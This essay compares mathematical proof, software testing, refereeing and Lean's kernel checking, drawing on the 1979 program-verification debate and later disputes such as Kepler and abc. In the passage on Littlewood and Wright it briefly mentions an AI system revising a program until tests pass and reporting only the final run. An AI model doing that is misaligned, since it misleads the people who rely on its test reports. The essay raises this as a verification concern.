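# Mathematical proof and software testing: is mathematics a special case for AI-assisted work?

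## What proofs, tests and reviews establish

Mathematicians accept a theorem because someone has proved it and other experts have read the proof. Software engineers mostly accept a program because it passes its tests, a colleague has read the code, and it keeps working in use. AI systems now produce both proofs and programs, often so long that nobody will read them in full, so how much each kind of acceptance is worth has become a practical question. Mathematics is often considered the easy case because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can now check which. Whether it is easier depends on what a given check covered, who or what carried it out, and what it left open.

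### Forty primes and a square

The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime for all forty whole numbers n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. Leonhard Euler remarked on this progression at the end of a short letter to Johann Bernoulli III, as Heffernan, Lord and MacHale recount in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*. At n = 40 the value is 1681, which is not prime because it equals 41 × 41.

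This was predictable with a little algebra. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), the value at n = 40 is 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41. Harvey Mudd College's *Formula for Primes?* gives the general result that no non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients yields a prime at every natural number. To prove this, suppose f is such a polynomial and f(a) is a prime p. Adding a multiple of p to a changes the value of f by a multiple of p, so p divides f(a + p), f(a + 2p), f(a + 3p) and so on. The only prime that p divides is p itself, so if all these values were prime, they would all equal p. This is impossible because a non-constant polynomial takes any one value only finitely many times.

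That argument is an informal proof, meaning one written in ordinary mathematical prose and meant to convince expert readers that it could be completed in full detail. It covers infinitely many polynomials at once, which no list of cases can do. It doesn't explain why adding a multiple of p to a has the effect it has (this can be seen by expanding the powers and looking at the terms), or why a polynomial cannot keep returning to the same value. A trained reader fills in both steps almost without noticing. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, points out that authors omit such steps on purpose, because a proof with everything written down would be too long for anyone to take in. However, a serious error may lie in a step that the author thought too obvious to write.

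### What a run of passed tests supports

Most software has to rely on evidence closer to the list of forty primes. A test suite runs a program on a finite set of inputs and checks each output against a rule. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It may be a stored answer or another program that does the same job, but often it is a person looking at a screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues found in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that testers in industry mostly lack a precise description of correct behaviour to compare against, and rely on human judgement instead.

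Testing every possible input is often impractical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that his university's computer used to multiply two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and although each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", and that a convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking inside the mechanism and reasoning about its structure. Hillel Wayne discusses an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*: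 if a function has few enough possible inputs to try them all, the tests amount to a proof.

Dijkstra's remark concerns certainty, but passed tests do support a weaker claim about how often a program fails. Suppose a program fails on at least one input in a thousand. Its chance of passing one randomly drawn test is at most 0.999, and its chance of passing 3,000 in a row is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if 3,000 random tests all pass, either the failure rate is below 0.1% or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If n random tests all pass and n is large, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

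This calculation multiplies 0.999 by itself 3,000 times, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Three thousand near-copies of one input provide little more evidence than one test. The testers must also draw the inputs at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in real use. A suite of awkward cases devised by a programmer may well find more bugs, but it does not justify the 3/n figure because it is not such a sample. Euler's forty primes meet neither condition, since they are consecutive values from the bottom of an infinite range.

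Engineers can sometimes meet these conditions. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that wanted to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The company had a simulator whose inputs, all parties agreed, were statistically representative of real emergencies. Treating demands as independent was an idealisation, but a reasonable one, because real demands on such a system come far apart and the system restarts after each. The parties also accepted that they had a sound test oracle, meaning that they could judge every response correctly. Under these assumptions, 4,603 demands without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met the target.

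Littlewood and Wright object to repeating a test at the same length after it fails and engineers fix the fault, because a system given the same test repeatedly will eventually pass even if nobody repairs anything. Under one of their proposed rules, if a system fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle a further 5,635 without failure. The same concern arises when a person or an AI system keeps revising a program until the tests pass and then reports only the last run.

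A failure rate of 0.1% was acceptable for the reactor because it had other lines of defence, but at that rate a service that handles a million requests a day would fail a thousand times daily. The method is also impractical for the much lower rates that engineers want where lives depend directly on the software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

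### Expert readers

Both fields rely on readers as well as on proofs or tests. In mathematics, journals ask experts to examine papers, a process called refereeing. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about it, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports and related letters. A paper often has only one referee, who typically checks the places where that kind of argument is likely to fail, and anything that looks suspicious, rather than every line of the proof. Referees report steps they cannot follow more often than they report mistakes. Almost all the interviewees held that the author bears the main responsibility for correctness, and one referee said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty". Mathematicians become more certain of a result later, as others use it without running into problems.

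In code review, other developers read a proposed software change before it is merged into the shared code. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied the practice at Google using the records of some 9 million reviewed changes. The author submits a change, a reviewer compares the old and new code and comments on particular lines, and the author revises until the reviewer approves. Changes there are small and usually have one reviewer. An early employee told the researchers that Google introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand.

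Refereeing and code review are therefore more alike than their reputations suggest. In both, the reader is typically one expert who knows whose work it is, reads selectively, and stops at the parts that are hard to follow. How many errors such readers catch has to be measured, and can't be deduced from the logic of proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail that a program can check every step. This removes the need for an expert reader, at least for checking the steps. People and AI systems write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software that also checks them. The most important one for recent AI work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013.

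Lean looks like a programming language to its users. A proof is a source file, and checking it resembles compiling a program. One command builds the whole project, and the build either finishes or stops with an error at a particular line. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes the stages. A parser turns the text into a tree. A component called the elaborator then expands the user's shorthand into a fully explicit expression in a much simpler core language. Finally, the kernel, a small program that implements only the rules of that core language, accepts or rejects the result.

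Much of what users write consists of tactics, which are commands to do things like simplify a formula or split a problem into cases. Each tactic is a program that tries to construct a piece of the proof, and some are very complicated. *Trust*, a page from a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that tactics don't need to be trustworthy because they only contribute expressions that the kernel then has to check. A faulty tactic therefore leads to a rejected proof and not to a false theorem. The person or AI system that chose the tactics doesn't need to be trustworthy either, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. This is the main technical reason for thinking that formal proof suits AI-generated work. Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, separates its kernel from its tactics in the same way.

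Proofs can be written as programs because of the Curry-Howard correspondence, which Philip Wadler describes in *Propositions as Types*. Every proposition matches a type (a description of a kind of data or function), and every proof of that proposition matches a program of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the type its author declared, which compilers for many ordinary languages already do.

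A Lean project can build even when a proof is incomplete or relies on a false axiom, because Lean allows users to write `sorry` where a proof is missing and to declare new axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a complete proof should show at most three, all of them standard principles of Lean's logic. Any other entry means that the author has assumed something extra or left a gap in the proof.

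For proofs of doubtful origin, the Lean manual recommends a further check with a tool called comparator. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. A person first states the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, with the same definitions and no unexpected axioms. In its strictest setting, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels. This guards against soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement and which Lean has had. The result still depends on the logic being sound, the kernels not all sharing a bug, and the trusted file stating the right theorem.

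### The right statement

The last of those assumptions is the only one that better checking software cannot remove. Lean checks a formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. People have to read that statement to judge whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what people intended.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a compact example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that define a statement called `FermatsLastTheorem`: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. It looks right, and it compiles. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Set a =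 b = c = 0 and n = 3, and both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Ruling out only that case would not help, since a = 0 and b = c = 1 refutes it as well. A correct version has to require positive numbers, for example:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The example separates whether a proof is valid from whether it proves the right statement, two questions that mathematicians usually treat as one when they call something a theorem. The kernel checks only the proof's validity, and the fact that Buzzard's lines compile shows only that they are well-formed.

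This mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. An error that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. Suppose the author had accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4. That statement is true, and its proof, which goes back to Fermat, is far easier than the proof of the full theorem. The kernel would accept the proof, the axiom list would be clean, and the file could still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and assign responsibility for it to the human.

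The work needed to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes little, because anyone who knows some mathematics and some Lean can check its one-line statement, and Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, already contains a version that human experts have reviewed. Other statements need far more background. The Xena post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib supplies, all of them needed just to state the conjecture.

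Software has the same problem. A program's specification, a precise description of what the program is supposed to do, corresponds to a theorem's formal statement. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and checking the proof, however carefully, would not have revealed the omission. Software also has a problem that pure mathematics doesn't. As *Trust* notes, a proof about a program applies to the running software only if the compiler has translated the program correctly.

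### A difference in kind?

Some software has a machine-checked proof, and most published mathematics, like most software, does not. People who think that proof makes mathematics different in kind can cite the forty primes as evidence that a proof covers cases that a sample of tests can miss. They can add that when a kernel checks the proof, its length and the referee's tiredness no longer matter. These advantages also apply to software: de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, writes of a compression program, "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." If machine-checked proof is what makes the difference, it distinguishes work that has such a proof from work that doesn't, whether the work is mathematics or software.

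The opposing position is that both fields rest on fallible specifications, tools and readers, and differ only in how often these fail and how soon anyone notices. Its defenders can point out that mathematicians, as Greiffenhagen reports, know their own literature contains many mistakes, and that when a kernel checks a proof, people must still judge whether the formal statement is the right one. The strength of this reply depends on how much judgement remains. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and has meant the same thing since the seventeenth century. Few people could specify what a web browser should do even in a thousand lines, and the requirements would change within a year.

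## The dispute since 1979 over whether programs can be proved like theorems

In the late 1960s the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to prove that a program does what it should by reasoning about its text instead of running it. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise, quotes Hoare's view that programming is "an exact science", in which deduction from the text of a program can in principle reveal every consequence of running it. Many researchers took up the work, but in 1979 three computer scientists argued that it was bound to fail, because a proof about a program could never do what a proof does in mathematics. In November 2026 two of the three used the argument again to attack AI-written proofs of theorems.

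### A small program proof

A proof in Floyd's style begins with an entry assertion, a condition that must hold when the program starts. It shows that the program will stop and that another condition, the exit assertion, will then hold. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University gave an example in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters about the dispute.

Maurer's eleven-line program sorts 100 numbers. It keeps a position I, which starts at 1, and compares the number at I with the next one. If the two are in order, I moves forward by one. If they are not, the program swaps them and moves I back by one, or forward if I is already at the start. The numbers up to position I are always in order, so the list is sorted if I reaches 100. But because I can move back as well as forward, it isn't obvious that it will reach 100.

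To show that it does, let U be the number of pairs, adjacent or not, that are out of order. Each swap lowers U by 1. The quantity 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass. A step forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap lowers it by 2 and the step back that follows raises it by 1, for a net drop of 1. A swap at the start of the list, followed by a step forward, lowers it by 3. While the program runs, U is at least 0 and I is at most 99, so the quantity is never negative. Since it is also a whole number, it can fall only finitely many times, so the program stops, whatever the 100 numbers are.

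### The argument of 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to a colleague at a blackboard and, if the colleague finds it interesting and plausible, circulates a draft and then sends it to a journal. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the theorem in their work, and their confidence grows as long as no contradiction turns up. Carl Friedrich Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers and squares, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.

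De Millo and colleagues argue that a written proof settles little by itself. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a more recent case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results. The two groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then reached the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its result. De Millo and colleagues conclude from such cases that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct mathematical errors.

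They argue that proofs about programs don't get this treatment. The proof for even a small program can fill dozens of pages with routine substitutions, and "Nobody is ever going to read it." People who don't read a proof can't simplify it, generalise it or borrow from it, and can only believe it blindly or not at all.

Real programs also lack the tidy statements that theorems have. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that over half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. An algorithm's specification can stay the same for centuries, but a working system's may change daily. Since altering a single line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to expect a proof of the old version to help with the new one. Somebody also has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification,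 and no formal proof can cover that step.

They predicted that nobody would ever verify a system of realistic size, and that an automatic verifier given a real program would output "NOT VERIFIED" however often the programmer revised it. Even if it did output "VERIFIED", they argued, the programmer still wouldn't know how safe the program was or within what limits it worked, and might be tempted to leave out safeguards. They cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

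### The replies

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist then at SRI International, rejected the starting point, denying in his letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* that "the correctness of a theorem is to be decided by a general election". He held that whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on what people think of it. He compared programmers who relied on tests alone to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem out on some diagrams. He asked only that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published the journal, request some argument that the programs it printed were correct, at the ordinary human standard of mathematicians.

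In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explains that the letter was a plea for this change of policy and that nobody took it as one. He also makes the sharper complaint that the 1979 paper offers a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in, though he admits that there were quite a few of them.

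Maurer went through the paper quotation by quotation. He pointed out that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and argued that they could come to trust a verifier in the same way. He also argued that most of a proof still holds after a program is changed, because a programmer who carefully alters one subroutine leaves the entry and exit assertions of the others as they were. De Millo and colleagues had cited *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived elementary mathematics from logic, as evidence that formal proof was hopeless in practice. Maurer estimated that a computer could check its 1,907 pages in under two hours, at 35 lines a page and a tenth of a second a line. But he conceded that nobody can prove what users want, so he expected verified programs to have bugs such as posting a cheque for $0.00 because no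 one had ruled it out.

Maurer also offered his sorting program as evidence that program proofs can be exciting. He had thought of the key idea a mile down the interstate from a colleague's office and rushed back to share it. De Millo and colleagues replied that this supported their own argument. They said he had kept thinking about the program because it was short and interesting, and would hardly do the same for a report-writing program in a company's accounting software. They had never doubted that people read proofs about algorithms. They added that there was no objective evidence that program proofs worked as well as even casual testing, which was a fair challenge in 1979.

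In another of the letters, Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, cited figures that support them from a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. Maintaining and enhancing existing systems took 48% of their staff time. Of that time, 40% went on enhancements that users had asked for and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. A proof that a program meets its specification helps with debugging but not with these enhancements, which change the specification.

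Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reported that the prediction about feasibility had failed. By then researchers had machine-checked proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the correctness of an optimising compiler and parts of operating systems. The 2009 paper also noted that the 1979 paper's own proposal, that a specification corresponds to a theorem and a program to a proof, is very nearly the Curry-Howard correspondence, which was already driving research on proof assistants. A checker built on that correspondence can take earlier theorems as given, so nobody has to write out the enormous derivations from first principles that had made formal proof look absurd.

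Asperti and colleagues agree that mathematics and programming are social, and see no conflict between that and formal checking. A proof has traditionally both certified that a statement is true and explained why. They take up a suggestion by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that computers could do the certifying and leave people to look for explanations. They don't want publication to depend on passing a formal check, because mathematicians have learned a good deal from proofs that turned out to be wrong. The obstacle they saw was labour, and they cite an estimate that formalising one page of a textbook takes a week's work.

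Together, the replies deny that belief is the same as correctness, that a proof needs readers before anyone can rely on it, that changing a program destroys its proof, and that large proofs are impossible. They do not dispute that specifications are long and keep changing, or that only people can say whether a specification is right.

### A proof about a model and a program on a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer attacked program proofs on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He thought De Millo and colleagues had misunderstood mathematics. According to Barwise, Fetzer regarded most published proofs as sketches of formal proofs, and the social process as a way of finding out which sketches are good. His own objection was that people use the word "program" both for an algorithm, which is a logical structure one can prove theorems about, and for something running on a computer,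 which is a physical cause of physical events. He argued that people can know about those events only from experience, and concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists, among them Mark Ardis and Victor Basili, replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about execution on real hardware. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had in effect promised such a guarantee. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a machine will do.

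Apart from the insults, not much disagreement remains. Barwise observes that there is a gap between the model and the thing modelled wherever people apply mathematics, and that the gap is less of a problem for computers than for most things, because people built them and know quite well how they work. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who has worked on formal verification for decades, replies similarly in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that theorems in physics are also about models, and that people use them to land spacecraft. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary.

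Paulson asked a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating system core whose functions all have machine-checked proofs. The colleague answered that the developers still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, speed, how the system works with other software, and whether its interface does what they intended. Tests have the advantage of running on a real machine, but they show only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Fetzer's objection is therefore correct, but it gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs.

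### The midpoint of a very long list

Binary search is a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. If lo and hi are the first and last positions left to search, it next checks position mid = (lo + hi)/2, rounded down.

A short proof shows that this is safe. Since lo ≤ hi, the sum lo + hi lies between 2 × lo and 2 × hi, so mid lies between lo and hi and the program never reads outside the list. The next range either starts at mid + 1 or ends at mid − 1, so each range is shorter than the one before and the search must end.

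That proof is about whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. In the programming language Java, a sum above this limit wraps round to a negative number. If lo is 1,200,000,000 and hi is 1,500,000,000, the sum should be 2,700,000,000, but the result is −1,594,967,296, and mid becomes −797,483,648. The list has no such position, so Java reports an error.

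The software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006) describes in *Extra, Extra* how this fault was found. Jon Bentley had proved a binary search correct and then tested it in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book from 1986, but nobody noticed the fault in it for two decades. Bloch had put the same fault into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. It can appear only when a list has about a billion entries, a size that was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

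Testing did no better than proof here. The program would have passed a statistical test using inputs typical of the 1980s, however long the test ran. The low failure rate implied by the results would have been accurate until the lists grew longer.

Maurer had described this kind of mistake seven years before Bentley's book came out. He wrote in his letter that a proof with no reference to word size is incomplete and needs a further proof about the program on its actual machine. The fix is to compute mid as lo + (hi − lo)/2. If lo and hi are both between 0 and 2,147,483,647 and lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo stays within the limit, and adding half of it to lo gives at most hi. No step overflows, so the original proof now holds for 32-bit arithmetic as well. Software can also find the fault automatically. The documentation of SBV, a tool for checking properties of programs, includes the faulty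 midpoint as an example. The tool finds that the addition can overflow. For instance, when lo and hi are both 2,147,483,647, the midpoint comes out as −1.

The new proof still assumes that the list is sorted, the compiler translates the program correctly and the processor adds correctly. Engineers can test these assumptions, and can replace some of them with further proofs. But a proof doesn't show which features of the machine its model has left out. Somebody has to think of overflow before they can prove that it doesn't happen. Bloch had trouble with this even while correcting the bug. In 2008 a reader pointed out that his first repair for C relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

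Pure mathematics does differ from software here. The theorem that no non-constant polynomial gives only primes is about the whole numbers themselves, so its truth does not depend on how any machine behaves. But an engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge has to worry, as a programmer does, about whether the physical object behaves as the mathematics assumes.

### The case against AI-written proofs

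In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. In response, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, applied the 1979 argument to mathematics itself. Mathematics had been their example of a field where people read the proofs. Now AI systems could produce mathematical proofs as long and unreadable as any program verification, at almost no cost, while human attention stayed the same. They called the release "industrial pollution". They objected that the checker is itself fallible software, and also argued from specification and from usefulness.

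The argument from specification is that before Lean can check a proof, someone or something must translate the conjecture into a formal statement, and an AI system may get the translation subtly wrong. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the difficulty with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to work one out. With hundreds of AI-written papers, DeMillo and Lipton say, readers have to spend days on the definitions before they can start on the proofs.

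They are right that a kernel cannot catch this, but their example supports them less than it seems to. If a formal definition of a solid had included the picture frame, the formula would have been false, like Buzzard's first version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Euler would have had to return to his definition when the proof failed. The greater danger is again a statement that is true but too weak, here because the definition of a solid is too narrow. Somebody who knows the subject has to check for such definitions, and that work grows with the number of new definitions, not with the length of the proof.

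DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", since mathematicians never stop refining the definitions. This repeats the 1979 prediction, which is harder to defend now. Mathematicians do keep refining definitions, but that doesn't invalidate proofs about the old ones.

The argument from usefulness is that a machine-checked proof may do little good even if the formal statement is right and the proof has no errors. If nobody can read the proof, it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. DeMillo and Lipton put its usefulness at "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

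Many mathematicians who don't object to computers would agree with part of this. William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, gives some evidence for this view. Quadratic reciprocity now has over two hundred published proofs, and if a proof were only a check, one would have been enough. When Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, other mathematicians understood the proof within days. Within a week Viazovska and four of them had adapted it to settle the problem in 24 dimensions, which a bare certificate could not have helped them do.

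Still, "effectively zero" is too low. A mathematician who knows that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples, and someone whose algorithm depends on it can use the algorithm with more confidence. Knowing that there is something to explain may also make it easier to look for an explanation. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically removes "if the conjecture holds" from theorems in the literature. That may be so, but anyone who relies on one of those theorems will care whether the conjecture is true.

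The argument from usefulness is also much weaker for software, where the dispute began. A passenger on a plane wants the control software to work and has no interest in learning a technique from its proof. In their 1979 response to the letters, De Millo and colleagues themselves wrote that to most of the world "the computer is a tool". Programmers who maintain code need to understand it, which is why Google introduced code review. But they need to understand the program and its specification more than the proof connecting them.

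DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging AI developers to pick one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody to explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result but a poor test of whether the proof is correct, since audiences miss errors and, as they note, the society does not treat acceptance as a certificate. An AI-written proof could pass if people had studied it first. DeMillo and Lipton object to proofs that nobody has digested, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

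### From social acceptance to the value of a machine check

Even if mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process, that doesn't show that machine checking adds little. Reading, restating and reusing a proof justify confidence because each is a chance to find a mistake. If the process didn't tend to expose errors, mathematicians' agreement would not be evidence that a theorem was true. A kernel's check is another way to find mistakes, and what it adds depends on which ones it catches that readers miss.

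In one of the 1979 paper's cases, Kempe's proof contained an invalid step that mathematicians took eleven years to find. A kernel would have rejected the step at once, if anyone had been able to write the proof out formally. In another case, American and Japanese topologists had motivated experts on both sides and still could not tell which proof was wrong. A kernel's one-bit answer, valid or invalid, would have given them the information they lacked. De Millo and colleagues collected these cases to show that acceptance is social, but the cases also show how slow and uncertain that social process can be at catching errors of reasoning.

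De Millo, Lipton and Perlis might answer that trusting a verifier is blind faith, as they wrote in 1979. It largely was then, because verifiers had no track record. Today people can read a verifier kernel's source code, write independent versions, try to break it and see how it holds up in use. This is also a social process, applied to one small program instead of to every proof. It carries a risk that ordinary reading doesn't, because a soundness bug can affect every proof that relies on the kernel, whereas one referee's oversight affects one paper.

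The inference from social acceptance does hold for some judgments. A proof checker's kernel cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving, whether its proof teaches anything, or whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Checking that match is a small task for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose one-line statement needs reading only once. For a verified version of the French railway's payroll, someone would have to read more than 3,000 pay rates and reread them whenever they changed.

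## Refereeing a hard proof: the Kepler and abc conjectures

In 1979, critics of program verification pointed to mathematics as the field where people do read proofs. Since then, expert readers have been unable to settle whether two proofs of famous conjectures are correct. Referees could not check all the computer calculations that Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on. Readers of Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture have never agreed on whether one step follows from the steps before it.

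### Three gigabytes of computation

When a greengrocer stacks oranges so that each rests in a hollow between those below, they fill about 74% of the space. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998. It reduced the problem from infinitely many possible arrangements to a large but finite number of cases, which computer programs handled. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, gives the proof's size as some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation.

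The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, gave the proof to a panel of referees. After years of work they reported that they were "99% certain" of it but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. The referees had found nothing wrong in what they could read, and the 99% expressed their judgement about the rest. Littlewood and Wright's 99% confidence in reactor software, by contrast, came from a count of passed tests.

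In 2003, with the review stalled, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the whole result, including the calculations. The project finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. That averages about a month's work and 2,000 lines for each of the 250 pages of text, though some of the effort went into the calculations.

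Flyspeck showed that the referees' opinion was right, but they could not have become certain by reading for longer, because nobody can read three gigabytes of calculation. A kernel can check the calculation, which leaves people to check the statement of the Kepler conjecture. That statement is short, so their job is much smaller than the panel's was.

In 2014 few theorems could justify 20 years of labour. Formalization has since become less laborious because of autoformalization, in which AI translates informal mathematics into formal statements and proofs. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced that it had autoformalized Viazovska and her collaborators' proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions. According to Hales, the result ran to about 500,000 lines, as long as Flyspeck, and came about a week after the company announced the 8-dimensional case. Pruning later cut it to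 about 200,000 lines.

### Five hundred pages in a new language

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. But for 3 + 125 = 128, r is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many triples have c greater than rᵏ.

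In 2012 Mochizuki, a respected mathematician in Kyoto, posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes why they were so hard to referee. The papers ran to about 500 pages and used a theory Mochizuki had developed in its own language, so nobody else was an expert in it. When specialists asked him to explain it in more familiar terms, he replied that he had defined everything clearly in the papers and that the specialists should study the theory from first principles. To do that, they would have had to put their own research aside for a long time.

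Early on, Vesselin Dimitrov derived a more usable version of Mochizuki's result and found counterexamples to it, so the original claim was false. Mochizuki then weakened one claim just enough to avoid them. Long proofs often need small repairs, but Granville reports that this repair was so small that people wondered whether the new version had counterexamples too.

In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix translated part of Mochizuki's argument into standard language and could not see how to get past a step called Corollary 3.12. They went to Kyoto to discuss it with him, and afterwards wrote that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified the theory. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He is the journal's chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Most mathematicians still do not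 accept the proof.

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that checked the argument and filled in its details, and the community accepted it. Mochizuki's proof, by contrast, passed a journal's refereeing without winning general acceptance. Perelman's readers could restate his argument in their own terms and agree that they had understood it. Scholze and Stix tried to do the same with Mochizuki's argument and failed.

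Fukui notes that nobody has formalised Mochizuki's argument. A successful formal proof would end the dispute without requiring anyone to accept the new theory on trust. The abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state, and definitions that appear only inside a proof cannot make a false statement provable, so readers would have to check those few lines rather than the 500 pages. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could object to the formalisers' translation as he did to Scholze and Stix's.

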